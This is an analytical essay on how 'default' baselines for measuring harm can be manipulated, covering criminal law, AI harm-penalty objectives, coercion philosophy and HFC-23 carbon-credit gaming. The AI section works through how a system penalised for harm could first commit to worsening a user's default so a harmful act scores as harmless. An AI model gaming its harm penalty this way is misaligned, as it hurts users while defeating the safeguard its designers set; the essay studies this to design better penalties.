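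Courts have differed on whether to look back to the preparation. In *Fain v. Commonwealth*, an 1879 Kentucky case, a man who became violent when woken went to sleep in the public room of a hotel with a deadly weapon on him, and killed someone. The court thought he deserved some punishment for going to sleep there armed, but it knew of no law under which it could punish him if he was unconscious when he killed. In 1951 a New Jersey court held a driver with a history of blackouts responsible for running over a pedestrian during one, because he could have foreseen the danger when he chose to drive. Robinson would convict both men of crimes based on their earlier decisions, as long as they were aware of the risk when they made them.

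### Critics and problems of proof

The legal theorist Larry Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, denies that there is any theoretical problem. A person can be culpable at one time and blameless later, and what he does later has no bearing on his earlier culpability. Judges need only assess him separately at each time. Alexander also thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to getting this right.

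Alexander and Robinson largely agree on the structure. They differ over how much the law needs to change, and Robinson has the better case. Assessing the earlier act separately is enough only if the law has an offence that fits it. Existing law may punish starting a forest fire, but it has no obvious offence for sending a false letter about a watch. Even where there is an offence, its penalty may ignore what the defendant was planning to do next. Alexander's approach works well for the mean version of Alice. She was culpable when she emptied her wallet, whether or not it made any difference to the tip, so her two steps can be assessed separately when judging culpability, though not when judging harm.

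In *Exculpation as Inculpation*, Christopher (2017) reports that most theorists would allow the contrived defence but punish the defendant for contriving it, while the criminal law mostly bars the defence because the defendant has "unclean hands". He calls the theorists' position seemingly paradoxical because the attempt to get a defence incriminates the defendant. It seems less paradoxical once the two verdicts apply to different acts. The arsonist is innocent of burning the farm at T2 but guilty of arranging, at T1, for someone to burn it.

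Proof is a more serious difficulty, as Robinson concedes. In an ordinary trial, a jury can infer what the defendant intended from what he was doing. Under Robinson's rule, it has to decide what the defendant was thinking about a future crime while he was doing something else, such as drinking or posting a letter. The Model Penal Code's drafters rejected a similar rule for drunken offenders partly for this reason. Robinson considers making the defendant prove that he had no such plan, but thinks US Supreme Court decisions may make this unconstitutional.

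A measure of harm avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on motive. If Alice would have left $20, the missing $25 harms the waiter by 0.15 whether she hid the money or forgot it. A regulator could calculate that figure without knowing her plans, but would then penalise Alice as heavily for forgetting the money as for hiding it.

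## A learning system penalised for harm at each step

Designers can penalise an automated system for measured harm, so that it loses points when it leaves someone worse off than the default. Because training favours whatever raises the score, such a system could learn to worsen the default without anyone having planned it. Whether this raises the score depends largely on when the designers set the default.

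In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens and colleagues propose that a system should maximise

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y).

Here U is the utility of the person affected, h is the harm of action a compared with the default action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default action. A system that maximises U alone will therefore accept any amount of expected harm if the expected benefit is slightly greater. A system that maximises V accepts a unit of expected harm only if it comes with more than 1 + λ units of expected benefit.

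They illustrate this with an AI assistant that manages an $80 investment for Alice. She expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. If it maximises the expected return, it multiplies the stake by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. If it penalises variance instead, it never makes the $10 trade, and with a heavy enough penalty it cancels the investment. If it penalises harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, it makes the $10 trade once λ is above about 12. Losses that the market would have caused anyway don't count against the assistant, which is sensible as long as it can't influence them.

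Richens and colleagues ensure this in their main analysis by considering one agent that takes one action, so there is no earlier step at which the agent could have changed what the default leads to. Anything the action can't affect belongs to the context x, which is the same whether the agent acts or takes the default.

They also prove that a system maximising V never chooses an action when another would give at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. This remains true if the relation between actions and outcomes changes, because the measure of harm changes with it. Designers would normally want the measure to adapt in this way. But a commitment that makes the default action worse also changes what actions lead to, so a system that made one would have a lower default. The theorem would still hold, since it concerns harm compared with the default after the change.

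### The dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues tested their objective on choosing a daily dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trial data. It predicts how much a dose reduces symptoms and allows the effect to vary between patients. The default action was a dose of zero, so harm was how much worse a patient did on the drug than she would have done without it.

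With λ = 0, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 it was 17.3 mg. Close to the best dose, a slightly larger improvement in symptoms brings much more harm. Lowering the dose could halve the expected harm while losing 0.2% of the improvement, or cut the harm by 90% while losing 2%. λ has to be large for the penalty to have an effect here because the harm is so small. With the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10 points.

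This shows that a harm penalty can make a treatment safer without giving up much. It doesn't test manipulation, because the system chooses a single dose and can't alter how patients would fare without the drug. A test would need at least one earlier decision. For example, a first course of treatment might leave patients dependent, so that stopping made them ill. A dose of zero at the next visit would then be a much worse default, and almost any dose would look harmless by comparison.

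A designer could avoid that result by comparing the patient with someone who had never taken the drug. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the analyst, but they discuss a similar problem in a badly designed trial where untreated participants get extra care. This makes the treatment look less useful than it is, so they suggest excluding the effect of the extra care. The same correction would work if researchers neglected untreated participants to make the treatment look better.

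### A commitment one step earlier

Suppose the first term of V is the system's own goal instead of the user's utility. Reaching the goal is worth 1, λ is 5, and the act that reaches it leaves the user's utility at 0.5 instead of 0.8. The harm is 0.3 and the penalty is 1.5, so acting scores −0.5. Refraining scores 0, so the system refrains.

Suppose the system can first make a commitment, like the racketeer's automatic device, that will leave the user at 0.2 unless the system acts. As in the opening example, the act then counts as harmless, so the system receives no penalty and gets the full 1. The example is constructed, and its results are inferences from the formula.

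Whether the plan works depends on how much harm the designers attribute to the commitment itself. Without the commitment, the user would have stayed at 0.8.

| Basis for scoring the commitment | Harm of the commitment | Score of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| **The user's state just afterwards** | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 1 |
| **Her final state if the default action follows** | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
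| **Her final state under the system's actual policy** | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

If the designers look only at the user's state just after the commitment, they find no harm because the threatened loss hasn't happened yet, so the plan scores higher than refraining. If they look ahead to the user's final state, the penalty for the commitment is more than the goal is worth, so the system neither makes the commitment nor acts.

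Richens and colleagues briefly extend their objective to sequences of decisions, using the treatment of major depression as an example. At each step, the penalty is λ times any shortfall in the system's reward compared with what the standard treatment would have earned from the same current state. The penalty covers only immediate harm, so it misses a commitment that does damage only later. Later losses still lower later rewards, but they receive the extra weight λ only if they count as harm when they occur.

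A system with an unselfish goal can still have a reason to manipulate. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, discuss an example from Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment saves 49% of men and kills 21% who would have lived without it, so survival rises by 28 percentage points. A system that maximised survival with a harm penalty of λ = 5 would withhold the treatment, because 0.28 − 5 × 0.21 = −0.77. But if it first cancelled the care that keeps untreated men alive, the treatment would no longer count as harming anyone, and the system would give it to everyone. More men would survive than if the system had left them alone, but the treatment would still kill the 21% the penalty was meant to protect.

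### What looking ahead costs

Scoring the commitment by the system's actual policy gives a harm of 0.3, the user's real loss, but only because the system would otherwise have refrained. With λ = 2, acting without the commitment scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the system would act anyway. The user would end at 0.5 with or without the commitment, so the commitment's harm is zero, and making it raises the system's score from 0.4 to 1. Likewise, the racketeer would have taken the fee even without the device. In this example, the problem arises whenever λ is below 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

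The designers can close this gap by assuming that the default action follows each step. Let v₀ be the user's final utility if the system takes the default action throughout, and let vₖ be her final utility if it takes its first k chosen actions and the default from then on. The harm of step k is max(0, vₖ₋₁ − vₖ). The differences over n steps add up to v₀ − vₙ, the user's whole loss, because the intermediate values cancel. Replacing negative differences with zero cannot lower this sum, so no preparatory step can bring the total penalty below λ times her loss. In the example, v₀ = 0.8, v₁ = 0.2 and v₂ = 0.5, so the harms are 0.6 and 0, compared with a real loss of 0.3.

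This method can also penalise harmless plans. Suppose a patient's utility is 0.6 without surgery, 0.9 after a complete operation, and 0 if the surgeon opens her up and then stops. The first incision has a harm of 0.6 because the harm is calculated as if the default action, doing nothing, will follow and leave her to die. A surgical robot with λ = 5 would face a penalty of 3 and never begin. If the designers instead assume that the robot will follow its actual policy and finish the operation, the incision leads to a utility of 0.9 and has no harm.

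Another approach leaves the commitment alone and corrects the act's score. The default-utility definition still gives the act a harm of 0.3, as in the opening example, and the penalty of 1.5 deters it. Richens and colleagues can get the same figure by excluding the causal path through the threatened loss, but someone has to identify that path in advance, and a learning system may find one that nobody anticipated.

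The default-utility definition requires a search through possible actions and sets of facts to hold fixed, though nobody has to choose the path. Richens and colleagues argue that this search makes the definition unsuitable for most machine learning, and that the definition can't handle even their aripiprazole model, in which doses and outcomes vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues point out that the calculation is much easier with only but-for causation, where nothing is held fixed, and say that this often suffices. It wouldn't suffice here, because the act counts as a harm only if the modeller holds the absence of the threatened loss fixed.

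### Fixing the default at the start

Designers could also compare everything the system does with what a default policy would have done from the beginning. In the example, that policy makes no commitment and doesn't act, so the user stays at 0.8. The whole plan then has a harm of 0.3, the same as acting without the commitment, so the commitment gains the system nothing, whatever λ is.

But a default fixed at the start can also make the system responsible for changes it didn't cause. This is clearest when the designers use the user's utility on the first day as the default, much as caps on carbon credits use past production. If the user then falls ill and drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the system counts as having caused a harm of 0.2 even if it has done nothing. If her life improves for unrelated reasons, the system can take the improvement away without penalty.

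Calculating how the user would have fared under the default policy is fairer, because the system is then not penalised for an illness she would have had anyway. But this requires a model of everything that could have happened since the start, and it still counts accidents. If the system moves her appointment by an hour and the bus she takes crashes, the system is penalised for her injuries, because under the default policy she would have been on a different bus. After a system has been running for years, accidents like this could make up much of the difference between her actual life and the one in the model.

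Comparing outcomes with the default policy from the start can also hide real harm. Suppose a system saves a patient who would otherwise have died and restores her to a utility of 0.9. A year later, it does something that leaves her at 0.5. Under the default policy she would be dead, with a utility of 0, so by this comparison the system has not harmed her. If the default is updated before the later action, 0.5 is compared with 0.9 and the harm is 0.4. A system that has helped someone shouldn't be free to hurt her afterwards, which is a good reason to keep updating the default.

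Designers can measure each step afresh, but by its final result under the system's actual policy. This gives the right answer for both this patient and the user in the two-step example. It requires a λ large enough to deter the harmful act when there is no commitment. The designers must also predict what the system will do next, which is difficult while training is still changing its policy.

### Harm penalties in recent work

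Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a harm penalty to a system that makes a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the total reward it receives over time. Li, Wu and Shi subtract a penalty from each reward, equal to a constant β times the probability that the chosen treatment gives a worse outcome than a reference treatment would. β plays the same role as λ, although the main version penalises how often harm occurs, not how large it is. A standard algorithm then learns a policy from the adjusted rewards.

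The comparison starts from the patient's current state and covers only the immediate outcome, so it would miss any harm a commitment causes later. The algorithm accounts for future rewards, which discourages it from making patients worse. But a policy could still gain by leading patients into states where the reference treatment works badly, because other treatments would then incur a smaller penalty. Li and colleagues also allow a reference policy in place of a fixed reference treatment, but this doesn't remove the problem, because that policy also starts from whatever state the patient has already reached.

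They applied the method to data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with monthly measurements over 60 months and four possible treatments. Without a penalty, the learned policy had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β = 5, and assuming no correlation between a patient's outcomes under different treatments, the outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8.1%. The treatment choices recorded in the data did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

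These results can't show whether the learned policy would have worsened the default. Li and colleagues estimated them from the months in which a patient's recorded treatment matched the policy's choice, giving more weight to months in which that treatment was rarer. The weights correct for the treatment given that month, but not for earlier treatments. The patients are therefore in the states that the recorded treatments produced, which may differ from those the learned policy would have produced.

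The simulations by Li and colleagues are closer to a test, because in them the policy affects later states. In the simpler one, a number X describes the patient's state. Without random noise, the outcome is 0.3 + 0.4X under the reference action and 0.3 − 0.2X under the treatment, so the treatment is harmful when X is above zero. At X = 0.5, the treatment gives 0.2 and the reference action gives 0.5. But the reference action also lowers X. After three rounds of it, X is about −0.23, and the reference action gives 0.21 while the treatment gives 0.35.

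A policy can thus make the treatment count as harmless by waiting until the default has declined. This isn't manipulation, because the reference action itself causes the decline. But the measured harm would fall in the same way if the system had caused the decline through some other action. Li and colleagues report the policy's outcomes and average harm. They don't report how the reference outcome changes over time, which would help distinguish a safer policy from a worse default.

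Scauda and colleagues limit harm instead of penalising it. They consider a single change from the treatments people already receive, which are the default, and maximise the average outcome while keeping the worst-case expected harm below a fixed amount. They use the worst case because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on both treatments. Under some conditions, the best plan is to rank groups by the average gain from switching divided by the worst-case harm, and to switch the highest-ranked groups first.

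A worse current treatment raises a group's rank. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the best treatment for a group works for 65% of patients. For patients whose current treatment works 20% of the time, the gain is 0.45 and the worst-case harm is 0.20, so the score is 0.45/0.20, or 2.25. For those whose current treatment works 15% of the time, the score is 0.50/0.15, or 3.33. Giving the second group priority is reasonable, since they have more to gain and less to lose. But someone who wanted to push a change through could make that easier by first letting the current treatment deteriorate. If the current treatment never worked, the worst-case harm would be zero and no limit could block the change.

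None of these papers tests whether a system will worsen its own default to avoid a harm penalty, and no published experiment on counterfactual harm appears to do so. Such a test may exist under another name in the large literature on safe reinforcement learning. A first test could extend the simulation by Li and colleagues with an action whose only effect is to make the reference action less effective later. Researchers could then see whether the system uses this action more often as β increases.

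## Patients, waiters and slaves: defaults that follow custom

The racketeer's device and a learning system's commitment both change what would otherwise happen to a person. These changes don't automatically alter the default utility d, because it is a level of well-being, not a prediction. But someone has to choose that level, and Beckers and colleagues often justify their choices by what people are used to, so an agent who can change what people are used to can also change d. They don't discuss anyone deliberately doing this, so the conclusions below about manipulation are inferences from their examples.

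### A new set every season

In the golf-club example, Beckers and colleagues set the default at no clubs because nothing suggests that Robin, the friend, is "entitled to expect golf clubs". They then add that Batman, who owns the clubs, is a professional golfer, that Robin has been his reliable caddy for many years, and that Batman has bought him a set at the start of every season. The default is now plausibly a new set, so H1 holds and Batman harms Robin by not buying one.

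They treat tips the same way. In the United States, a diner who leaves nothing harms the waiter, because waiters almost always get a tip and depend on tips for much of their income. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, leaving nothing does no harm.

This gives people a reason not to be generous. Suppose Robin's utility is 0.8 with a new set and 0.7 without one. A golfer who buys Robin a new set every season for ten seasons and then stops does a harm of 0.1. A golfer who never buys one does no harm, although his caddy has gone without for all eleven seasons. The generous golfer gets credit for a benefit only until his gifts become customary. Someone who expected to be judged this way might give nothing, or give so irregularly that no custom formed.

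Neglect has the opposite effect. Suppose a carer lets a woman's well-being drop from 0.8 to 0.5 and keeps it there. Suppose also that each year people's idea of what is normal for her moves halfway towards her current level. Measured against that norm, the harm is 0.3 in the first year, 0.15 in the second and 0.075 in the third. It totals just under 0.6 over ten years, although she has lost 0.3 a year, or 3 in total.

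A patient carer could avoid even that if the default is an interval whose lower end is always 0.05 below last year's level. The carer can then reduce the woman's well-being by 0.05 each year. It reaches 0.5 after six years, and H1 fails each time.

Custom is a safer default when the person being judged has little influence over it. One diner can't change what Americans tip, but Batman may be the only person who buys Robin golf clubs, so he creates the custom. The measured harm also depends on whose habits count. A regular customer who has always left $5 on a $100 bill does a harm of 0.15 by the general custom and none by his own. A restaurant has more influence than a diner, and could print "no tips expected" on the menu without raising wages. If custom sets d, diners who leave nothing would then no longer count as harming the waiter, although he depends on tips as much as before.

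### The patient who gets used to his medication

Beckers and colleagues also let d follow a patient's habits. A doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps the patient stable at a utility of 0.5, or operate. Surgery kills him (utility 0) with probability p and otherwise cures him completely (utility 1). If p is 0.1, surgery has an expected utility of 0.9, so it is the better choice by that measure.

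They first set d at 1, which they consider reasonable if the patient finds any departure from his normal health unacceptable. They give the harm of medication as 0.5 and the expected harm of surgery as p, here 0.1. If the patient has been taking the medication for some time and has got used to it, they set d at 0.5. Medication then does no harm, while surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, or 0.05. (The printed sentence assigns both of these figures to medication, evidently by mistake.)

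The figures for d = 1 don't follow from the paper's own definition, which compares the patient's condition with d or with what the alternative would have given him, whichever is lower. A patient who dies in surgery would have had 0.5 on medication, so his harm is 0.5, not 1. Multiplying by p gives an expected harm of 0.05 for surgery. A patient on medication would have had 1 if he had survived surgery, which has a probability of 0.9, so the expected harm of medication is 0.45. The published figures seem to come from subtracting each outcome from d and ignoring the alternative.

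| Expected harm when p = 0.1 | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| **d = 1, as published** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **d = 1, by the definition** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **d = 0.5** | 0 | 0.05 |

The harm of medication returns to 0.5 if the model has a separate variable for the fatal complication. A patient on medication never had the complication, so the modeller can hold it at "did not occur", as with the cannonball, and conclude that surgery would have cured him. Nothing similar raises the harm of surgery to 0.1. With d = 1, surgery does less harm on any of these figures, so the error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that changing d reverses the ranking.

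Beckers and colleagues want to capture the idea that nobody should risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. That is reasonable, and a man who has arranged his life around his tablets may well refuse surgery that carries a one-in-ten chance of death. But in their model, getting used to the medication doesn't improve his life, because its utility stays at 0.5. If he had adapted, the modeller could raise that utility to, say, 0.8, which would reduce surgery's advantage from 0.4 to 0.1. Lowering the default d instead leaves him as badly off as before but stops counting his condition as a loss.

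### A doctor who controls the wait

For values of d between 0.5 and 1, the expected harm of medication is 0.9 × (d − 0.5), and the expected harm of surgery stays at 0.05. The two are equal when d is about 0.556. If d falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over two years, medication becomes the less harmful choice after a little more than 21 months. If p is 0.3, the change takes less than 14 months, although surgery still has the higher expected utility.

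A doctor who profits from repeat prescriptions has a reason to let those months pass. If he could have operated at the start, a judge can still find the harm by examining the first visit, when d was 1 and medication had an expected harm of 0.45.

A waiting list makes the harm harder to find. While no surgeon is available, medication is the best the doctor can do, so H2 fails, as it did for the diner with a nearly empty wallet. By the time a surgeon is free, the patient is used to the medication, so H1 fails. The doctor counts as doing no harm at either visit, yet the patient stays at 0.5 when early surgery would have given him an expected 0.9.

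To find the loss, a judge would have to examine the hospital's decision to let the list grow so long. If that decision is a variable in the model, d can't fall because of it, just as d couldn't fall because of the poisoning. For a patient who would have had surgery if the list were shorter but instead stays on medication, the decision has an expected harm of 0.45. But many waiting lists result from shortages that the hospital didn't choose. In those cases the shortage is part of the context, and the definition allows d to fall because of it.

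### Gambles in a brain scanner

Beckers and colleagues use a shifting default to explain an experiment from *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference* (Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016). The researchers asked 21 adults in a brain scanner to choose repeatedly between a sure sum and a gamble. The gamble offered an equal chance of double the sum or nothing, so both options were worth the same on average. Each person completed four blocks of 140 choices. The sure sums ranged from £1 to £5 in two blocks and from £2 to £6 in the other two, and a panel announced the range before each block. At the end, each participant received the result of one randomly selected choice.

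Sums between £2 and £5 appeared in both kinds of block, so the researchers could check whether context changed how people treated the same choice. On average, participants gambled about equally often in both contexts, even on the overlapping sums.

A difference appeared only when Rigoli and colleagues accounted for individual tastes. People who gambled more on larger sums were more likely to gamble on a given sum when it was large for its block, while people who gambled more on smaller sums were more likely to do so when it was small for its block. The researchers concluded that a given sum has a higher subjective value in a low-value context.

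A default utility that falls in the low-value blocks may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it. Someone who only wanted to minimise harm would accept any sure sum at or above the default, because accepting it does no harm and gambling might. Such a person would gamble only on small sums, if at all. But of the 16 participants whose choices depended on the size of the sum, half gambled more on large sums.

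The timing is more relevant to manipulation. The effect was already present in the first 20 choices after a change of context, and it didn't grow during the block. People apparently needed only the announcement, not time to get used to the new range. If defaults work the same way, a doctor might not have to wait 21 months. He could tell the patient at the first visit that people with this disease normally live on tablets.

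That would be a large step from this experiment, in which people chose small sums for themselves and nobody judged whether anyone was harmed. A closer test would let one participant set the range for another and profit from low payments. Observers could then judge whether a low payment harmed the second participant. Only some of the observers would know who had set the range.

### The slave's day without a beating

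Philosophers who study coercion have a similar problem, because whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what they compare it with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Coercion*, the mainstream view before 1969 was that coercion meant using or threatening force and violence. That year, in an essay also called *Coercion*, Robert Nozick argued that coercion depends on how a proposal changes the consequences of a person's actions.

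In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) describes Nozick's main example. An owner beats his slave every day, for reasons unconnected with the slave's behaviour. One day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task that the slave would dislike, but less than a beating. This proposal is an offer compared with the normally expected course of events, in which the owner beats the slave, but a threat compared with the morally required course, in which he is neither beaten nor enslaved.

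When the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, Nozick compares the proposal with whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course, so the proposal is a threat. In another example, a drug supplier who normally sells an addict his dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morally, the supplier shouldn't sell him the drug at all. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick compares the new demand with that and counts it as a threat too.

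Applying these comparisons to d is a further inference, because making a threat is different from doing harm. Suppose the slave's utility is 0.1 on a day with a beating, 0.3 if he does the task instead, and 0.8 if he is free. If custom sets d at 0.1, the proposal benefits him by 0.2, but the owner gets that credit only because of the earlier beatings. If d is 0.8 and the owner could free him, making the proposal instead harms him by 0.5.

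If people prefer whatever leaves them better off, Nozick's rule sets d at the customary level or the morally required level, whichever is higher. Years of neglect then can't push d below what morality requires. But generosity can still raise it, because Robin prefers a season with new clubs. In an example Zimmerman takes from Daniel Lyons, a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women, a threat he couldn't make if he had never given. Zimmerman considers this coercive, although the donor has no duty to give and his demand may be just.

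Harry Frankfurt objected that using the expected course as the default makes a seller's ordinary price rise count as a coercive threat. Zimmerman agrees that this classification is wrong, at least when the customer can get a better price elsewhere.

Nozick's appeal to preference creates a further risk, because preferences adapt too. A slave who had come to believe he deserved the beatings might not prefer the morally required course, and the owner's proposal would then count as an offer under the rule.

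### Rights and obstacles

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer based the comparison on rights. In his view, an offer is coercive only if it leaves the recipient no reasonable choice and accepting it leaves her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the person making it. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before saving a drowning swimmer offers her something better than drowning, but she has a right to his help without paying. By this test, a passing sailor with no duty to rescue her could make the same demand without coercing her.

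The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that Wertheimer accepts several baselines and chooses between them according to the issue in dispute. This makes sense when a court has a specific question to settle. It also gives the parties a reason to argue about what the question is, as they could under Norcross's contextual view of harm.

Zimmerman tries to explain coercion without appealing to rights. He always uses the normally expected course of events as the default, so the slave-owner makes a genuine offer, but he calls it a coercive offer because the slave would much rather start from a different situation. To exclude idle wishes, he requires that the preferred situation be feasible and that the person making the offer actively prevent the recipient from being in it. An owner who didn't originally enslave the recipient still meets this second requirement if he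 stops him from freeing himself.

He illustrates this with the only two factory owners on an island. A kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach, and plans to return the next day to offer him a terrible job as an alternative to starving. B gets there first and makes the same kind of offer. Zimmerman thinks either offer would exploit the man, but only A's would coerce him, because only A took away his chance of a better job on the mainland. The test can also count an offer as coercive because of an earlier act that did no damage by itself. If someone secretly removes the life jacket from a non-swimmer's boat, and the boat later capsizes, his offer to rescue her for her life savings is coercive, although he didn't put her in the water.

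Zimmerman's approach works well when an agent removes the better alternative, as when a dictator abolishes civil rights and then gives them back as rewards for unpleasant work. It is less useful against neglect. A hospital that leaves a patient waiting usually fails to provide something, and Zimmerman doesn't count that as preventing the patient from having it. In such cases he also counts the cost of providing it against the feasibility of the better alternative.

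Zimmerman doesn't entirely avoid motives and rights either. He compares two prosecutors who each charge a man with drug trafficking and then offer to accept a guilty plea to a lesser charge. One believes she can prove trafficking, and the other knows his case is weak and brings the charge only to frighten the man. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, so intention matters in at least some cases. He also considers a man who steals a car and uses it for years, until its owner takes it back and offers to let him have it again if he does a disagreeable task. The owner has removed the man from a situation he strongly preferred, but had every right to do so. Zimmerman is unsure whether this is coercion and says we may have to give up some intuitions in favor of the theory.

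### Custom, earlier condition and entitlement

Besides custom and entitlement, the person's own past could set the default, d. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends the view that an event harms someone if and only if it causes her to be worse off in some respect than she was before. The same event can therefore also benefit her in another respect.

We can compare the three approaches on the cases above, assuming that the patient is entitled to surgery and the caddy only to his wages.

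| | Patient still on medication | Slave who does the task | Caddy with no new clubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual utility** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **d from custom** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **d from condition just before** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **d from entitlement** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If custom sets the default, only the caddy may count as harmed, because his employer has been generous for years. That is a poor result for a measure meant to protect people, although the caddy may have a real complaint if he turned down other work because he was counting on the clubs.

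A default based on a person's earlier condition is harder to manipulate with threats. The shop owner had a utility of 0.8 when the racketeer came to collect, whatever his device would have done at midnight, so taking the fee left her 0.3 worse off than before. The carer who reduces a woman's well-being by 0.05 a year also counts as harming her, since each reduction leaves her worse off than the year before.

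If harm means making someone worse off than before, keeping a person in a bad state doesn't count as harm. The comparison could instead use an earlier date, such as the day before the patient fell ill or the owner captured the slave. But someone has to choose that date, and a man born into slavery was never free. Comparing with the past also misses the harm of holding someone back. A child whose parents stop her from learning to read is no worse off than before, even though she is worse off than she should be.

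Basing the default on entitlement handles both problems and removes both incentives that custom creates. The slave's default stays at 0.8 however long the beatings last, and Batman can buy Robin a set of golf clubs every year for ten years without owing him an eleventh. The idea is old. John Locke required people who claim land to leave "enough, and as good" for others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a kind of baseline.

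Deciding what people are entitled to is difficult. Legal rights are an unreliable standard, because whoever makes the law can weaken them. A slave state can deny slaves any right to freedom, and a health ministry can remove an operation from the list of treatments it provides. Moral rights don't change so easily, but people disagree about them. A judge who used them to set the default d would have to settle that disagreement before measuring any harm.

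Harm would then depend on a prior theory of wrong. Zimmerman makes the same complaint about coercion. If a wage offer is coercive only when it violates someone's rights, people must settle the dispute about rights first, and after that they don't need to know whether the offer was coercive. If a beating is harmful only because the slave has a right not to suffer it, the harm can't be the reason he has that right. A regulator couldn't use a finding of harm to show that a practice was wrong, because the finding would already assume that it was.

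Beckers and colleagues claim that harm is morally neutral, and there is good reason to take this seriously. Investigators can establish that a drug left patients worse off than healthy people before anyone decides whether the manufacturer did wrong, and people who disagree about blame can accept the finding. They also criticise Richens and colleagues for using the agent's ethical obligations to choose the default action.

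Yet their own remark about what Robin is entitled to expect brings a norm into the default utility. This needn't make the verdict a moral one. If everyone is entitled to a well-being of at least 0.8, a forest fire that leaves a woman at 0.3 harms her even though nobody is to blame.

A general level of this kind creates a different problem. If the woman is at 0.3 because she is poor, a stranger who walks past without giving her ten dollars also harms her, since she is below her default and he could have made her slightly better off. Under Wertheimer's wording he would not harm her, because her default depends on what she has a right to from that particular person. But nobody has rights against a forest fire, so Beckers and colleagues would need another default for natural events, and they want a single analysis that covers both natural events and human actions.

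## Factories paid to destroy a gas they chose to produce

Some climate and electricity schemes pay companies for cutting emissions or demand below a default level. In both, investigators have found companies that seem to have raised the default and then collected money for coming back down. These cases show how companies respond to the incentive and how well several remedies worked. They can't expose a flaw in any philosophical definition of harm, because none of the schemes measures harm to a person.

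### When the waste is worth more than the product

Factories make HCFC-22 as a coolant for refrigerators and air conditioners and as a raw material for the plastic PTFE. The process also creates a waste gas, HFC-23. In the Kyoto Protocol's first round of emissions targets, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) puts the typical waste rate (HFC-23 as a share of HCFC-22 output) at 1.5–4%. Plants usually vent the gas unless a regulation, a payment or a voluntary commitment gives them a reason not to.

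The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let industrialised countries use credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for keeping one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, out of the atmosphere. For an HFC-23 project, the default was the amount of gas the plant would have vented without the project.

At a waste rate of 3%, producing a tonne of HCFC-22 also produces 30 kg of HFC-23, and destroying that earned 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits. In 2004 the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, warned of a scenario in which a credit sells for $10 and costs $0.30 to generate. The credits would then net about $4.50 per kilogram of HCFC-22, more than twice what the HCFC-22 costs to make. That figure fits a waste rate of about 4%. At 3%, the credits would net $3.40, still more than the production cost. Credit prices later rose much higher,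 peaking above €24 in 2008, while destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

A plant could raise its default by making more HCFC-22 than its customers wanted, or by letting its waste rate rise. A higher waste rate is normally a loss, because less of the raw material becomes HCFC-22. But going from 1.5% to 3% would earn about 175 extra credits per tonne of product, worth some $1,700 at the Oeko-Institut's prices, and lose perhaps 20 kg of HCFC-22.

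If the plant destroys all the extra HFC-23, that gas never reaches the atmosphere, but the credits may still raise emissions elsewhere. Each credit lets its buyer emit a tonne, and no real reduction offsets that tonne if the destroyed gas would not otherwise have existed. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch adds, in *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), that HCFC-22 is itself 1,810 times as potent as carbon dioxide, so making more of it to get credits does further damage.

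### Plants that ran cleaner when nobody paid

The CDM's Executive Board knew about the problem early, and by September 2004 it had asked for a review of its method for HFC-23 projects (UNFCCC, 2005). A later note from the UNFCCC's Methodologies Panel describes two caps meant to address the problem. A plant could claim credits only on output up to its highest annual production between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate used in the calculation could not exceed 3% or the plant's lowest annual rate in a past reference period, whichever was lower.

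Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from registered projects to compare periods when plants could claim credits with periods when they couldn't. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits. Total HCFC-22 output seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules.

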